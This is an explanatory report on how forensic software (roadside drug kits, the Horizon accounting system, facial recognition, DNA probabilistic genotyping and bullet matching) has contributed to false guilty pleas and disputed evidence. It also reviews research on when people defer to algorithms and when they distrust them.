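Innocent people do plead guilty. *Commonalities in false guilty plea cases* (2025) reports that about a quarter of nearly 3,300 known American exonerations followed a guilty plea. Pleas account for a far larger share of all convictions, but this doesn't show that they are more accurate than verdicts, because someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge usually gets a short sentence and has little reason, or money, to spend years trying to overturn the conviction. The drug cases in Houston came to light only because a laboratory kept testing old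 evidence.

### Roadside drug tests in Houston

Police in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, tested suspected drugs with cheap chemical kits that change colour when they react with a drug. Harmless substances can produce the same colours. A 2014 audit by the county's prosecutors found that 298 people had pleaded guilty to drug possession before laboratory tests showed no drugs in their samples, according to the ABA Journal's *298 Texas drug suspects pleaded guilty before lab tests showed roadside drug*.

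Amy Albritton, a defendant in Houston, told her court-appointed lawyer that she was innocent. By her account in ProPublica's *Common Roadside Drug Test Routinely Produces False Positives*, he was unmoved because he thought the test proved that the police had found crack in her car. The prosecutor offered 45 days in jail, of which she would probably serve half, and the maximum sentence was two years.

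Her lawyer apparently trusted the kit completely, but the offer would have been tempting even if he hadn't. If a conviction at trial brought the maximum sentence of 730 days, accepting 45 days meant less expected jail time as long as her chance of conviction was above about 6 per cent. Her chance could have been higher than that even with a jury that was very sceptical of roadside tests.

Many of the 298 couldn't post bail and pleaded guilty to get out sooner. Waiting for the laboratory could have kept them in jail longer than their sentences would. In the counties that Anderson and colleagues studied, identifying a drug took 72 days on average, while Albritton expected to serve about 22.

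Some of these defendants may have believed the tests, since someone who thinks he has bought a drug has no reason to doubt a positive test. Medill on the Hill's *Texas County Highlights U.S. Plea Bargaining Problem* (2016) describes Eric Polk, whom police arrested in 2014 with a powder that tested positive for ecstasy. He received six months in jail, and two months later the laboratory found that the powder wasn't ecstasy.

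The county's prosecutors later required a laboratory to confirm any positive field test before they accepted a plea, and Houston's police stopped using the kits in 2017. ProPublica's *Houston Police End Drug Tests That Helped Produce Wrongful Convictions* reports that the police cited the danger of handling fentanyl and didn't mention the false pleas. A Texas commission on wrongful convictions recommended laboratory tests in all such cases, and prosecutors in Portland, Oregon, changed their policy after a similar review.

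Requiring laboratory confirmation means that a plea no longer depends on anyone's trust in the kit. But defendants who can't pay bail stay in jail while they wait for the result, so the requirement works best if the laboratory is fast or judges release people. Confirmation is also impossible if the field test uses up the entire sample, as it did in another Harris County case, described in an opinion from the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals. The defendant pleaded guilty to possessing cocaine without knowing that nothing was left to test. Prosecutors later agreed that his plea was involuntary and that they would probably have dismissed the case had they known the sample was gone.

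### The Post Office and Horizon

In Britain, accounting software helped produce false guilty pleas on a larger scale. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and had to repay losses the Post Office held them responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted them itself for theft, fraud or false accounting. A public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Wyn Williams estimated in July 2025 that British courts had convicted about 1,000 people in cases that used Horizon data.

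Jo Hamilton ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire. The Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, showed a shortfall of about £36,000, and the Post Office charged her with theft, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop the theft charge. It had made clear that it would not accept a plea that blamed Horizon.

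Hamilton's plea had some factual basis. Like many subpostmasters, she had signed accounts that she knew didn't balance, because she couldn't explain the gap or afford to fill it. But the gap itself came from unreliable records. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others, many of which had followed guilty pleas, in *Hamilton and others v Post Office Limited*. It held that the prosecutions had depended on Horizon's reliability, and that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose known problems.

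The Post Office publicly insisted that Horizon was robust, and English courts presumed that computers worked correctly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it. Some subpostmasters suspected the software but couldn't examine it, while others assumed they had made a mistake, especially after the Post Office told them that nobody else had such problems.

Subpostmasters who did go to trial could see that blaming the software was risky. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of theft after her defence had used an expert to challenge Horizon. A Post Office lawyer wrote afterwards that he hoped the case would dissuade other defendants from attacking the system. This is an unusually direct example of bargaining in the shadow of a trial, since one jury's trust in the software could now influence people who would never face a jury.

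Fear of prison was probably at least as important as trust in Horizon in leading people to plead guilty. England's usual discount for an early plea is at most a third, much less than many American defendants receive, but dropping a theft charge could greatly reduce the risk of prison. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions, whether from verdicts or guilty pleas.

### Arrests after a facial recognition match

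Nijeer Parks came close to pleading guilty because of a facial recognition match. In January 2019 a man accused of shoplifting in Woodbridge, New Jersey, fled from the police, hit a police car and nearly struck an officer. He left behind a fake driving licence. Two witnesses confirmed that the photograph on it showed the man they had seen, and a facial recognition search then linked that photograph to Parks, whom the witnesses had not identified. CNN (2021) reports that police, a prosecutor and a municipal judge approved a warrant with seemingly no other evidence.

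Prosecutors offered Parks six years in prison and told him they would seek 20 if he refused, according to Biometric Update's *NJ man wrongfully arrested based on facial recognition sues police and prosecutors*. The break-even probability of conviction is 30 per cent, so the jury's likely view of the match mattered much more than in Albritton's case. Parks knew the match was wrong. He still seriously considered the offer because of his previous experience with the criminal justice system, Law & Crime reports.

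Parks spent his savings on his defence instead of pleading guilty. A judge in a higher court demanded evidence beyond the software's match, and prosecutors dropped the case in November 2019. So the police and prosecutors had trusted the software far more than the judge did, and Parks benefited from the judge's demand only because he had held out for most of a year.

Facial recognition can also make other evidence look stronger than it is. In 2018 someone stole about $3,800 in goods from a shop in Detroit, and a facial recognition search using a poorly lit security image led police to Robert Williams. Police then showed six photographs to a security contractor who hadn't witnessed the theft. Kovera (2023), in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, an expert report for Williams's lawsuit, points out that the contractor already knew the software had found a suspect. The contractor compared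 the photographs with a still from the video and took seven minutes to choose Williams.

The identification in that file was hardly independent of the software match, though the two would look like separate pieces of evidence to a lawyer reading it. The software had searched a huge database for somebody who resembled the thief, so an innocent man it selected was likely to look more like the thief than the other five men did. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios as if they were independent would greatly exaggerate the case against the suspect.

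Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that Detroit's police settled with Williams in June 2024. The police agreed not to arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. The second restriction matters more in practice, because police rarely admit to relying on the software alone.

In June 2025 a Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Reid, a Georgia man who had spent nearly a week in jail after a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error leads to $200K*. Parks, Williams and Reid all avoided conviction, which is partly why their cases are known. If an innocent person accepted a plea offer like the one Parks received, the conviction would appear to confirm the match, and the police would have little reason to look for anyone else.

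## How does forensic software reach its results, and how can it be wrong?

The search that led police to Nijeer Parks looked for faces resembling a photograph. Probabilistic genotyping software, which laboratories now use routinely, is more ambitious. It calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample supports the claim that a particular person contributed to it. The two leading programs are TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix. STRmix's makers announced in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories used it and that it had featured in over 690,000 cases worldwide, according to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026). Most known disputes about the programs' results come from the data and assumptions that people enter, though the code has had faults too.

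### From a stain to a number

DNA laboratories examine about twenty sites in the genome, called markers, where people carry different variants, or alleles. At each marker, a person inherits one allele from each parent, and the two may be the same. The laboratory copies the DNA many times and runs it through an instrument that produces a chart of peaks. The position of a peak identifies the allele. The peak's height, measured in relative fluorescence units (rfu), roughly indicates how much of that allele the sample contained.

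A clean sample from one person gives one or two peaks at each marker. A mixture from two people can give up to four, and the chart doesn't show which peaks came from the same person. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares such a mixture to several fingerprints on top of one another. It reports that different laboratories agree on good samples from one person but have produced a wide range of results from the same mixtures.

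Very small samples cause further problems. A contributor's allele may fail to show up (drop-out), stray alleles can appear from background DNA (drop-in), and the copying process creates small false peaks beside real ones (stutter). The random match probability is calculated as if the analyst could read the whole profile, so it doesn't account well for these effects.

Before the program runs, the laboratory chooses an analytical threshold, the height below which it ignores peaks. A high threshold removes noise but also discards some real alleles. TrueAllele mostly avoids this choice by modelling the noise. The analyst also estimates beforehand how many people contributed to the sample. Counting peaks gives only a minimum, because people share alleles. The Federal Judicial Center's *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*, a guide for American judges,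 warns that a four-person mixture could look like a mixture of two or three.

The program then searches for combinations of people that would explain the peaks. It starts with a guess about each contributor's alleles, how much DNA each left and how far that DNA has degraded. It calculates the peaks that guess would produce and compares them with the real ones. It then changes the guess slightly and usually keeps the change if the fit improves. Sometimes it keeps a worse fit, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first decent explanation. After a great many repetitions, the combinations that explain the peaks well have come up most often, and the program gives them the most weight. Because the changes are random, two runs on the same sample give slightly different answers. Statisticians call this method Markov chain Monte Carlo.

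Finally, the program brings in the suspect's profile and calculates:

likelihood ratio = Σ w × P(G if the suspect contributed) ÷ Σ w × P(G if he did not)

Here G is one possible set of genotypes (each contributor's pair of alleles), w is the weight for how well that set explains the peaks, and Σ means the sum over all sets. The top line includes only sets that contain the suspect's genotype. In the bottom line, a stranger takes his place, so the probabilities depend on how common the alleles are in the population.

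### A missing allele at one marker

Suppose a stain from one person shows only allele C at some marker, and the suspect has C and D. If the test were perfect, this result would clear him, but D may have dropped out, meaning that the test failed to detect it. Assume that the test misses an allele with probability d if the person has one copy and d² if the person has two, and that it produces no stray signals.

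If the suspect left the stain, C showed up and D didn't, which has a probability of d(1 − d). If someone else left it, that person might have two copies of C. One in ten alleles in the population is a C, so 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of people have two. Or the person might have one C and some other allele that dropped out, and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, of people have one C. So:

likelihood ratio = d(1 − d) ÷ [0.01(1 − d²) + 0.18d(1 − d)]

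| Chance that an allele goes undetected (d) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 |

If we assume the test misses things 1 per cent of the time, the stain is weak evidence that the suspect is innocent. If we assume 10 per cent, the same stain and profile are weak evidence against him. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by 1 − d reduces it to d ÷ (0.01 + 0.19d). The direction therefore reverses when d is about 1.2 per cent, and the ratio can never exceed 5, however unreliable the test.

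The program multiplies results across markers, so small differences grow. Five independent markers like this one would give a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.4 if d were 1 per cent and about 490 if it were 10 per cent.

STRmix and TrueAllele estimate d, the chance of drop-out, from peak heights. If C is a tall peak, a D from the same person should also have appeared, but if C barely clears the threshold, D could easily have fallen below it. Laboratories check these estimates with samples from known people. The risk of error is greatest when a sample is fainter or more degraded than any in those tests.

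The denominator of the likelihood ratio also depends on who the "someone else" might be. Programs usually assume a stranger. At a clean marker where the suspect has two different alleles, each with a frequency of 0.1, two per cent of strangers have the same pair, but about 30 per cent of full brothers do, so the likelihood ratio for that marker drops from 50 to roughly 3. If the suspect has a brother who might have committed the crime, the usual figure is misleading because it compares the suspect with a stranger.

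### Two programs and a plastic bag

In a federal case in California, a man accused of drug possession asked for DNA tests on the packaging. The psychologist William Thompson, who advised the prosecution, reports in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023) that STRmix and TrueAllele were both used to analyse the same sample. With STRmix, the findings were 24 times more probable if the defendant was not a contributor than if he was. With TrueAllele, they were between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable, depending on the reference population.

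Both developers replied that their programs had agreed, because both results pointed away from the defendant. The results did point the same way, but their size also matters. Suppose the other evidence had put the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of his DNA being on the bag. The STRmix result would lower those odds to about 4 to 1, a probability of 81 per cent. The lowest TrueAllele result would lower them to 1 to 12,000.

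Most of the gap seems to come from the threshold. The laboratory ignored peaks below 40 rfu when it ran STRmix, while TrueAllele used peaks down to about 10 rfu. In a commentary on Thompson's article, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023) count 210 peaks in TrueAllele's data and 24 in STRmix's. Perlin, who works at Cybergenetics, and his co-authors then ran STRmix at a range of thresholds. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), including John Buckleton, one of STRmix's creators, did the same in their reply, *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, and also tried assuming a third contributor.

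| Analysis of the same sample | Who ran or reported it | Times more probable if the defendant was not a contributor |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 40 rfu, two contributors | Reported in the case | 24 |
| TrueAllele, about 10 rfu | Reported in the case | 1.2 to 16.7 million |
| STRmix, 90 rfu | Perlin and colleagues | 3.35 |
| STRmix, 20 rfu | Perlin and colleagues | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, 10 rfu | Perlin and colleagues | 4.8 million |
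| STRmix, 25 rfu, two contributors | Kalafut and colleagues | 125,000 |
| STRmix, 25 rfu, three contributors | Kalafut and colleagues | 20 |
| STRmix, 10 rfu, three contributors | Kalafut and colleagues | 4 |

Perlin and his co-authors conclude that more data gave more information. Their figures only roughly support this, since the 38 peaks at 20 rfu gave a stronger result than the 54 peaks at 10 rfu. Some of the extra peaks may have been noise or fit the defendant by chance.

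The assumed number of contributors made an even more striking difference. Kalafut and colleagues saw no sign of a third person in the sample and added one only to show the effect. At 25 rfu, the likelihood ratio fell from 125,000 to 20. An additional unknown person can account for peaks that would otherwise count against the suspect, so the ratio moves towards 1, where it supports neither side. This would usually weaken the evidence against someone who did contribute.

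Thompson thinks analysts should repeat such analyses with different thresholds and numbers of contributors, and report any large differences. The STRmix developers strongly disagree. Laboratories fix the threshold when they test their instruments, so that nobody can adjust it to get the result they want. An analyst who tried several settings would also have no way of telling which result was best, since nobody knows who touched the bag.

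They are right that the reruns can't identify the correct number, but the reruns can show that the number depends heavily on a setting, which a judge or lawyer would surely want to know. An analyst who decides in advance which alternative settings to run, and reports all the results, has little opportunity to pick a favourite. Both sides accept that the better remedy is to test the software on known samples to find out which settings work.

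Thompson also objected to the figure of 24 itself. STRmix reports the lower end of a range to allow for uncertainty in its calculation. This is cautious when the evidence incriminates someone, but when the evidence points to innocence, the lower end is the most extreme figure in the range and overstates the case for the defendant. Kalafut and colleagues answered that they knew of no discussion of this by the relevant standards bodies, and that STRmix didn't give its users the upper end.

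According to Perlin and colleagues, the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence and offered a plea agreement. The court accepted it in March 2023, so no jury had to interpret the DNA evidence.

### The Hillary case

In the California case, both programs' results at least favoured the defendant. Their results differed more in the case of Oral Nicholas Hillary, a former university soccer coach. Prosecutors in Potsdam, New York, accused him of strangling his ex-girlfriend's 12-year-old son in 2011. Police had DNA from under the boy's fingernails, about 99 per cent of it the boy's own.

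The state police first sent the data to Cybergenetics for analysis with TrueAllele. The judge later described the results as inconclusive, according to Amsterdam News' *Nick Hillary case takes new twist* (2016). Kalafut and colleagues quote an email from Perlin saying that the best runs were around neutral and most counted against a match. The prosecution then went to Buckleton, who used STRmix and obtained a likelihood ratio of 526,000, or 335,000 at the lower end. The STRmix developers' account, *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, reports that eleven alleles above the laboratory's threshold matched Hillary's and none were unexplained.

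The threshold is again the likely explanation. Buckleton's analysis left out peaks below 50 rfu, while Cybergenetics looked at fainter peaks and found many markers that didn't fit Hillary. In its announcement *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016), Cybergenetics accuses its competitor of "subjectively choosing some of the data". This is a bit unfair, because Buckleton used the threshold the police laboratory had set. But if the fainter peaks were real, leaving them out turned a neutral or mildly favourable result into strong evidence of guilt.

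Buckleton also calculated a modified random match probability of one in 39 million, which made the evidence look about 74 times stronger than his likelihood ratio did. He warned that this kind of figure tends to overstate the evidence when alleles may have dropped out. Probabilistic genotyping may have problems, but the older method could be much worse on a sample like this one.

Judge Felix Catena accepted that scientists generally considered STRmix reliable, but excluded its results because the police laboratory had never tested the program on its own samples. For his analysis, Buckleton had to borrow settings from other laboratories. Catena tried the case without a jury and acquitted Hillary in September 2016.

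### Testing the programs on known mixtures

Charles Berger, a forensic statistician, has compared such disagreements to those between two weather forecasters. You could judge which forecaster to believe from their records over the last thousand days, but not from the disagreement alone. Laboratories build a similar record for DNA software through validation. They mix DNA from known people and check whether the program gives high likelihood ratios to contributors and low ones to everyone else.

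If the program's model is correct, the likelihood ratios of people who did not contribute to a mixture should average 1. So at most one non-contributor in 1,000 can have a ratio of 1,000 or more, and at most one in a million can have a ratio of a million or more. Researchers can test this by comparing each mixture with huge numbers of invented profiles and counting how many reach each level. If too many do, the program is overstating the evidence.

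The developers have done a lot of this testing. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, written by software developers in 2021, lists several large-scale tests of STRmix on people known not to have contributed to the DNA samples. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, reports that another study combined validation work from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures and found that STRmix performed consistently across testing kits, instruments and proportions of DNA. STRmix's results were also generally within a factor of ten of those from EuroForMix, a program whose code is public. Perlin and colleagues cite eight peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele, on mixtures of up to ten people. Perlin is an author of seven, which makes outside checks more valuable, though it doesn't mean the studies are wrong.

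*A tale of two PG systems* (2024) compared STRmix and TrueAllele on 48 mock casework samples, each with two to four contributors. The programs reached the same conclusion in about 91 per cent of 152 comparisons. In 12 of the 14 exceptions, only one program was inconclusive. In the other two, one program's result supported the claim that the person had contributed and the other's opposed it. Agreement was noticeably weaker for people who had left less than 100 picograms of DNA, the content of about fifteen cells. Using a threshold of 10 rfu in STRmix brought the results for these people closer together.

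An overall agreement rate of 91 per cent is reassuring for an ordinary mixture, but it is less helpful to a defendant whose supposed contribution is 1 per cent of a degraded sample. The disagreements are concentrated in cases like this, which are also the cases in which analysts most need software.

Butler and colleagues take a similar position in NIST's review, published in December 2024. They consider probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, but think its reliability in a particular case should be judged from tests on known samples of similar complexity, not from a general statement. They found that the public validation data lacked the detail an outsider would need to assess how reliable laboratories' work is. The tests laboratories use to check their analysts also mostly involve easy samples, such as two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA.

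Several laboratories invited the NIST team to inspect their data privately. The team refused, reasoning that the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories and still couldn't examine the evidence. This was sensible, but it meant the team could not judge the quality of the unpublished data.

Butler and colleagues also conclude that a sample has "no single, true likelihood ratio", because the figure always depends on assumptions and methods. Some figures are still better than others, as with weather forecasts. A single forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain can't be right or wrong, but a forecaster is doing a bad job if it rains on only half of the days given that forecast.

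Outside checks can also go wrong. In *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, Riman, Iyer and Vallone ran two programs on hundreds of known mixtures at NIST, but they misused one of them, EuroForMix. The three acknowledged this and published partial corrections, according to Kalafut and colleagues. If NIST scientists can misuse such a program in a planned study, a busy police laboratory presumably can too.

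### Faults in the code

Even a well-tested program can contain mistakes that the tests didn't trigger. In December 2014 Queensland's health department, which ran the state's forensic laboratory, noticed something wrong with a STRmix result. The developers found a coding fault, which they called a "miscode", and issued a corrected version within a week.

STRmix (2016) explains in *Statement relating to STRmix miscodes* that the fault occurred only in an unusual combination of circumstances. The analyst had to have assumed a known contributor, such as the victim, as well as the suspect and at least one unknown person. It also had to be possible for the unknown person to have the same profile as the known one, which mostly happened when the analyst had assumed more contributors than the peaks required. The developers had considered this combination very unlikely and had not specifically tested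 for it.

They estimated that the fault changed the likelihood ratio by about a factor of ten, in either direction. South Australia's laboratory found 15 affected calculations among roughly 17,000. When it repeated them, all 15 results moved in the defendant's favour. It reissued five statements. The largest change among these lowered the reported figure from about 13 million to 500,000, and another lowered it from 2 to 1. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs. New Zealand's laboratory identified seven profiles for review out of about 3,700 and reissued no statements.

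A drop in the likelihood ratio from 13 million to 500,000 would rarely change a verdict, and a ratio of 2 is weak evidence even before it drops to 1. An error of this size would matter most at a ratio of perhaps 100 or 1,000, where the verdict depends more on the other evidence. The developers knew of no false inclusions caused by the fault. Their figures for South Australia and New Zealand don't show how much it mattered in Queensland, where most of the changed results were.

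By May 2024, STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* listed fifteen faults that had affected likelihood ratios, most of them only slightly. In older versions, every analysis that began between midnight and 1 a.m. used the same sequence of random numbers. In some later versions, a setting that adjusts for shared ancestry could change by itself, depending on the computer's speed. If a very long run produced a number too large for the program to store, the program could wrongly exclude a real contributor, though the developers say an analyst who checks its diagnostics should notice.

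Publishing this list of faults counts in STRmix's favour, since a company that publishes no such list may just have looked less hard. But users or outside laboratories found at least the first two faults, one of them by repeating the calculations by hand, which suggests that outsiders can find things that developers miss. The Federal Judicial Center reports that outside audits of the Forensic Statistical Tool, which New York City's laboratory developed and has since abandoned, found problems in the source code that mattered in individual cases.

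Even a program with no coding errors can only calculate who might have contributed DNA, not how it got there, which was the problem in Farah Jama's case. Butler and colleagues point out that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can produce nearly the same likelihood ratio.

### Scores for faces and bullets

Facial recognition software turns each photograph into a long list of numbers. Its developers train it on many pictures of the same people, so that two photographs of one person usually produce more similar lists than photographs of different people. To search for a suspect, the program compares the list for the crime scene image with the list for every photograph in a database, scores each pair for similarity and ranks the results.

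The highest score in a facial recognition search identifies the closest resemblance in the database. It is not the probability that the two photographs show the same person, and it doesn't account for how many people look similar. If the offender isn't in the database, someone else will still have the highest score. Police can require a minimum score, but some wrong candidates may still exceed it. Suppose one comparison in 100,000 between different people exceeds the minimum, and the database has ten million photographs of different people. The search will then produce about 100 wrong candidates, plus the offender if he is in the database.

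Police usually have a person check the candidates, but ordinary people make surprisingly many mistakes when comparing unfamiliar faces, as Edmond, White and colleagues (2021) stress in *Facial Recognition and Image Comparison Evidence*. A database search makes the task harder because it picks out lookalikes, which was also the problem with the photo line-up that included Robert Williams. Edmond and colleagues want courts to demand proof that both human examiners and algorithms are accurate.

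Bullet-matching programs compare two particular bullets rather than searching a database. A gun barrel has spiral grooves, and the raised strips between them, called lands, scratch the bullet as it passes. Examiners traditionally compare these scratches by eye under a microscope. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) describes a program that starts with a 3D scan of each scratched area. The program takes a cross-section, cuts off the edges and smooths the rest into a wavy line called the "signature".

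The program takes several measurements of how similar two signatures are and feeds them into a random forest, a large collection of decision trees trained on pairs of known origin. The forest gives each pair of lands a score between 0 and 1. Because it isn't known in advance which lands on the two bullets correspond, the program looks for the rotation that gives the best overall agreement, then averages the scores of the lands paired in that rotation. In the examples Rogers and Vanderplas showed mock jurors, a pair from the same gun scored 0.989, a pair from different guns scored 0.034, and an inconclusive pair scored 0.34.

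A score of 0.989 does not mean there is a 98.9 per cent chance that the bullets came from the same gun. In the same example, two test shots known to have come from the gun scored only 0.976. The score is not a likelihood ratio either. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how often such scores occur for bullets from the same gun and from different guns. If 90 per cent of same-gun pairs and 1 per cent of different-gun pairs scored 0.95 or more, a score in that range would have a likelihood ratio of 90. If 10 per cent of different-gun pairs scored that high, the ratio would be only 9.

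Those percentages probably depend on the gun and the condition of the bullet. Barrels that a factory cuts one after another with the same tool may leave similar scratches, and a damaged bullet may preserve too few scratches to tell the barrels apart. In 2020, Susan Vanderplas and other researchers tested the program on gun models that were not in its training data. She and Rogers consider this kind of test essential before any laboratory uses the program.

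## When do people defer to software, and when do they distrust it?

A score of 0.989 from a bullet-matching program sounds more scientific than an examiner's opinion that two bullets match, even to someone who doesn't know what the score means. The program also lacks an examiner's career interests and hunches about the defendant. But few people know how such programs work, nobody can cross-examine one, and almost everyone has seen a computer make a serious mistake.

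Psychologists have documented both deference to software and distrust of it. Algorithm appreciation means giving a machine's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output, especially after seeing it err. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Appreciation alone isn't a mistake, because someone can prefer a machine for good reasons and still check its work.

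### The founding experiments

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to use business students' application data to predict how well the students had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw how each had turned out. Others saw the results of their own predictions, of both, or of neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

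The model was more accurate than the participants, but it made mistakes. People who had seen it at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Four further studies had similar results. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes one explanation. People expect machines to be perfect, so they take any error as a sign that the whole system is faulty, while they blame a human's error on circumstances.

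In an experiment from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and then guessed again. Half of them thought the estimate came from an algorithm and half thought it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

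The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 for the algorithm and 149 for other people. The effect size, d, which is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, was 0.42. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Even the people who thought the advice came from an algorithm probably gave it too little weight. The advice was the average of 415 people's guesses and was within a pound of the truth. People generally do best to move halfway towards advice from just one person picked at random. So people can prefer software's advice to a human's without over-trusting the software.

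The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, participants who hadn't seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human. Later writers cited those studies as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, but the experiments tested only how seeing a model's or a human's results affected people's choices. Dietvorst and colleagues relied on earlier research when they wrote of a wider resistance to algorithms. People's preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's judgment and their own. National security professionals relied on algorithms less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

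### Attitudes now that AI is common

Newer research suggests that people's reactions depend on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors, covers 163 studies and 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by a larger margin (d = 0.50). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for others, such as job interviews and medical diagnoses.

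By this account, people should be fairly willing to trust software that compares DNA profiles, and much less willing to let it decide whether someone is guilty. A trial requires only the first kind of trust, although the match may largely decide the verdict.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a separate meta-analysis of consumer research with 76,142 participants, found a slight average aversion to AI (d = 0.21) that had almost disappeared in the most recent years. Reactions were more negative in public safety, probably the category closest to policing. Effects were smaller in more realistic studies, which is a reason not to expect large ones in court. People liked robots better than plain algorithms in the first meta-analysis but less in this one, so the averages probably depend a lot on which studies the researchers included.

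People still show some aversion to AI advice. In two experiments in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), people took longer to evaluate medical advice from AI than from a human. In the second experiment, they also agreed with the AI less often on difficult cases. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (2026) concludes from earlier research that resistance to AI advice is neither universal nor stable.

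### Checking faces with a computer's help

The experiments closest to forensic work are about comparing faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers twelve difficult pairs of photographs and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. Some saw only the photographs, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from either a computer or a human. The labels were right only half the time. The researchers excluded 33 volunteers, mostly or entirely because they had failed an easy check with celebrity faces.

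Volunteers wrongly matched photographs of two different people 25 per cent of the time when the pair was labelled "same", 17 per cent when it was labelled "different" and 19 per cent when it had no label. The labels changed how much resemblance people required before calling a pair a match, without making them worse at telling faces apart. The average answer moved by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale.

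Labels from a computer and from a human had almost the same influence, although 18 per cent of the volunteers asked about other people distrusted people to identify faces, and only 8 per cent of those asked about computers distrusted computers. Apparent automation bias may therefore be a readiness to go along with any earlier opinion. Nobody had warned the volunteers that the labels weren't usually right, and it would have been reasonable to give them some weight if they had been.

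Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested how people respond to software that is highly accurate. In five experiments, participants judged whether the faces in 84 pairs matched, working alone. They then judged another 84 pairs, and this time some participants also saw a decision from simulated software. Real software had made no mistakes on these photographs, so the researchers made up some errors for the simulated version. In most of the experiments, they placed these errors on the pairs that were hardest for the real software to classify.

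| Software's accuracy | People alone | Same people with the software |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, and people knew this | 75% | 83% |
| 98%, with a similarity score for each pair | 76% | 87% |
| 93%, and people knew this | 77% | 84% |
| 93%, but people didn't know | 74% | 81% |
| 55%, and people knew this | 74% | 74% |
| 55%, but people didn't know | 76% | 75% |
| 90%, with mistakes on easy pairs | 75% | 83% |
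| 90%, with mistakes on hard pairs | 77% | 83% |

Accurate software helped people considerably, with effect sizes for accuracy from 0.73 to 1.46, but they would have done even better if they had copied all its answers. In the first experiment, the software made two mistakes in 84 pairs, while the people using it made about 14 because they overruled it many times when it was right.

Participants also failed to correct the software when it was wrong. In the same experiment, when the software wrongly declared that two different people were the same person, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. That figure comes from only two pairs of photographs, but the last experiment had a similar result with more pairs. Accuracy fell even when the software made mistakes that at least 89 per cent of people would have avoided on their own.

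The same people trusted the software both too little and too much, because they couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong. This weakens the common assurance that a human always checks the result. On average, the checkers in these experiments corrected some of the software's mistakes but added many more of their own. They were lay people paid £2.50, but Carragher and Hancock cite research in which passport officers were no better than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces.

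### Scores, rankings and criminal records

A police facial recognition search returns a list of candidates, often with scores or personal details attached. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 Americans to compare a surveillance image of a criminal with three candidates, all presumably innocent people the researchers had found online. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

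People thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the criminal. The average ratings were 4.21, 3.58 and 3.20 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the scores explained about 10 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between participants. But the scores did not affect whom people picked. Among the 110 who chose somebody, each candidate received about a third of the choices.

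In another task, the candidates had random biographies instead of scores. One had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison when this crime happened, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51 per cent chose the man who had committed similar crimes, while 26 and 23 per cent chose the others. A damaging biography apparently influenced the final choice more than a high score did.

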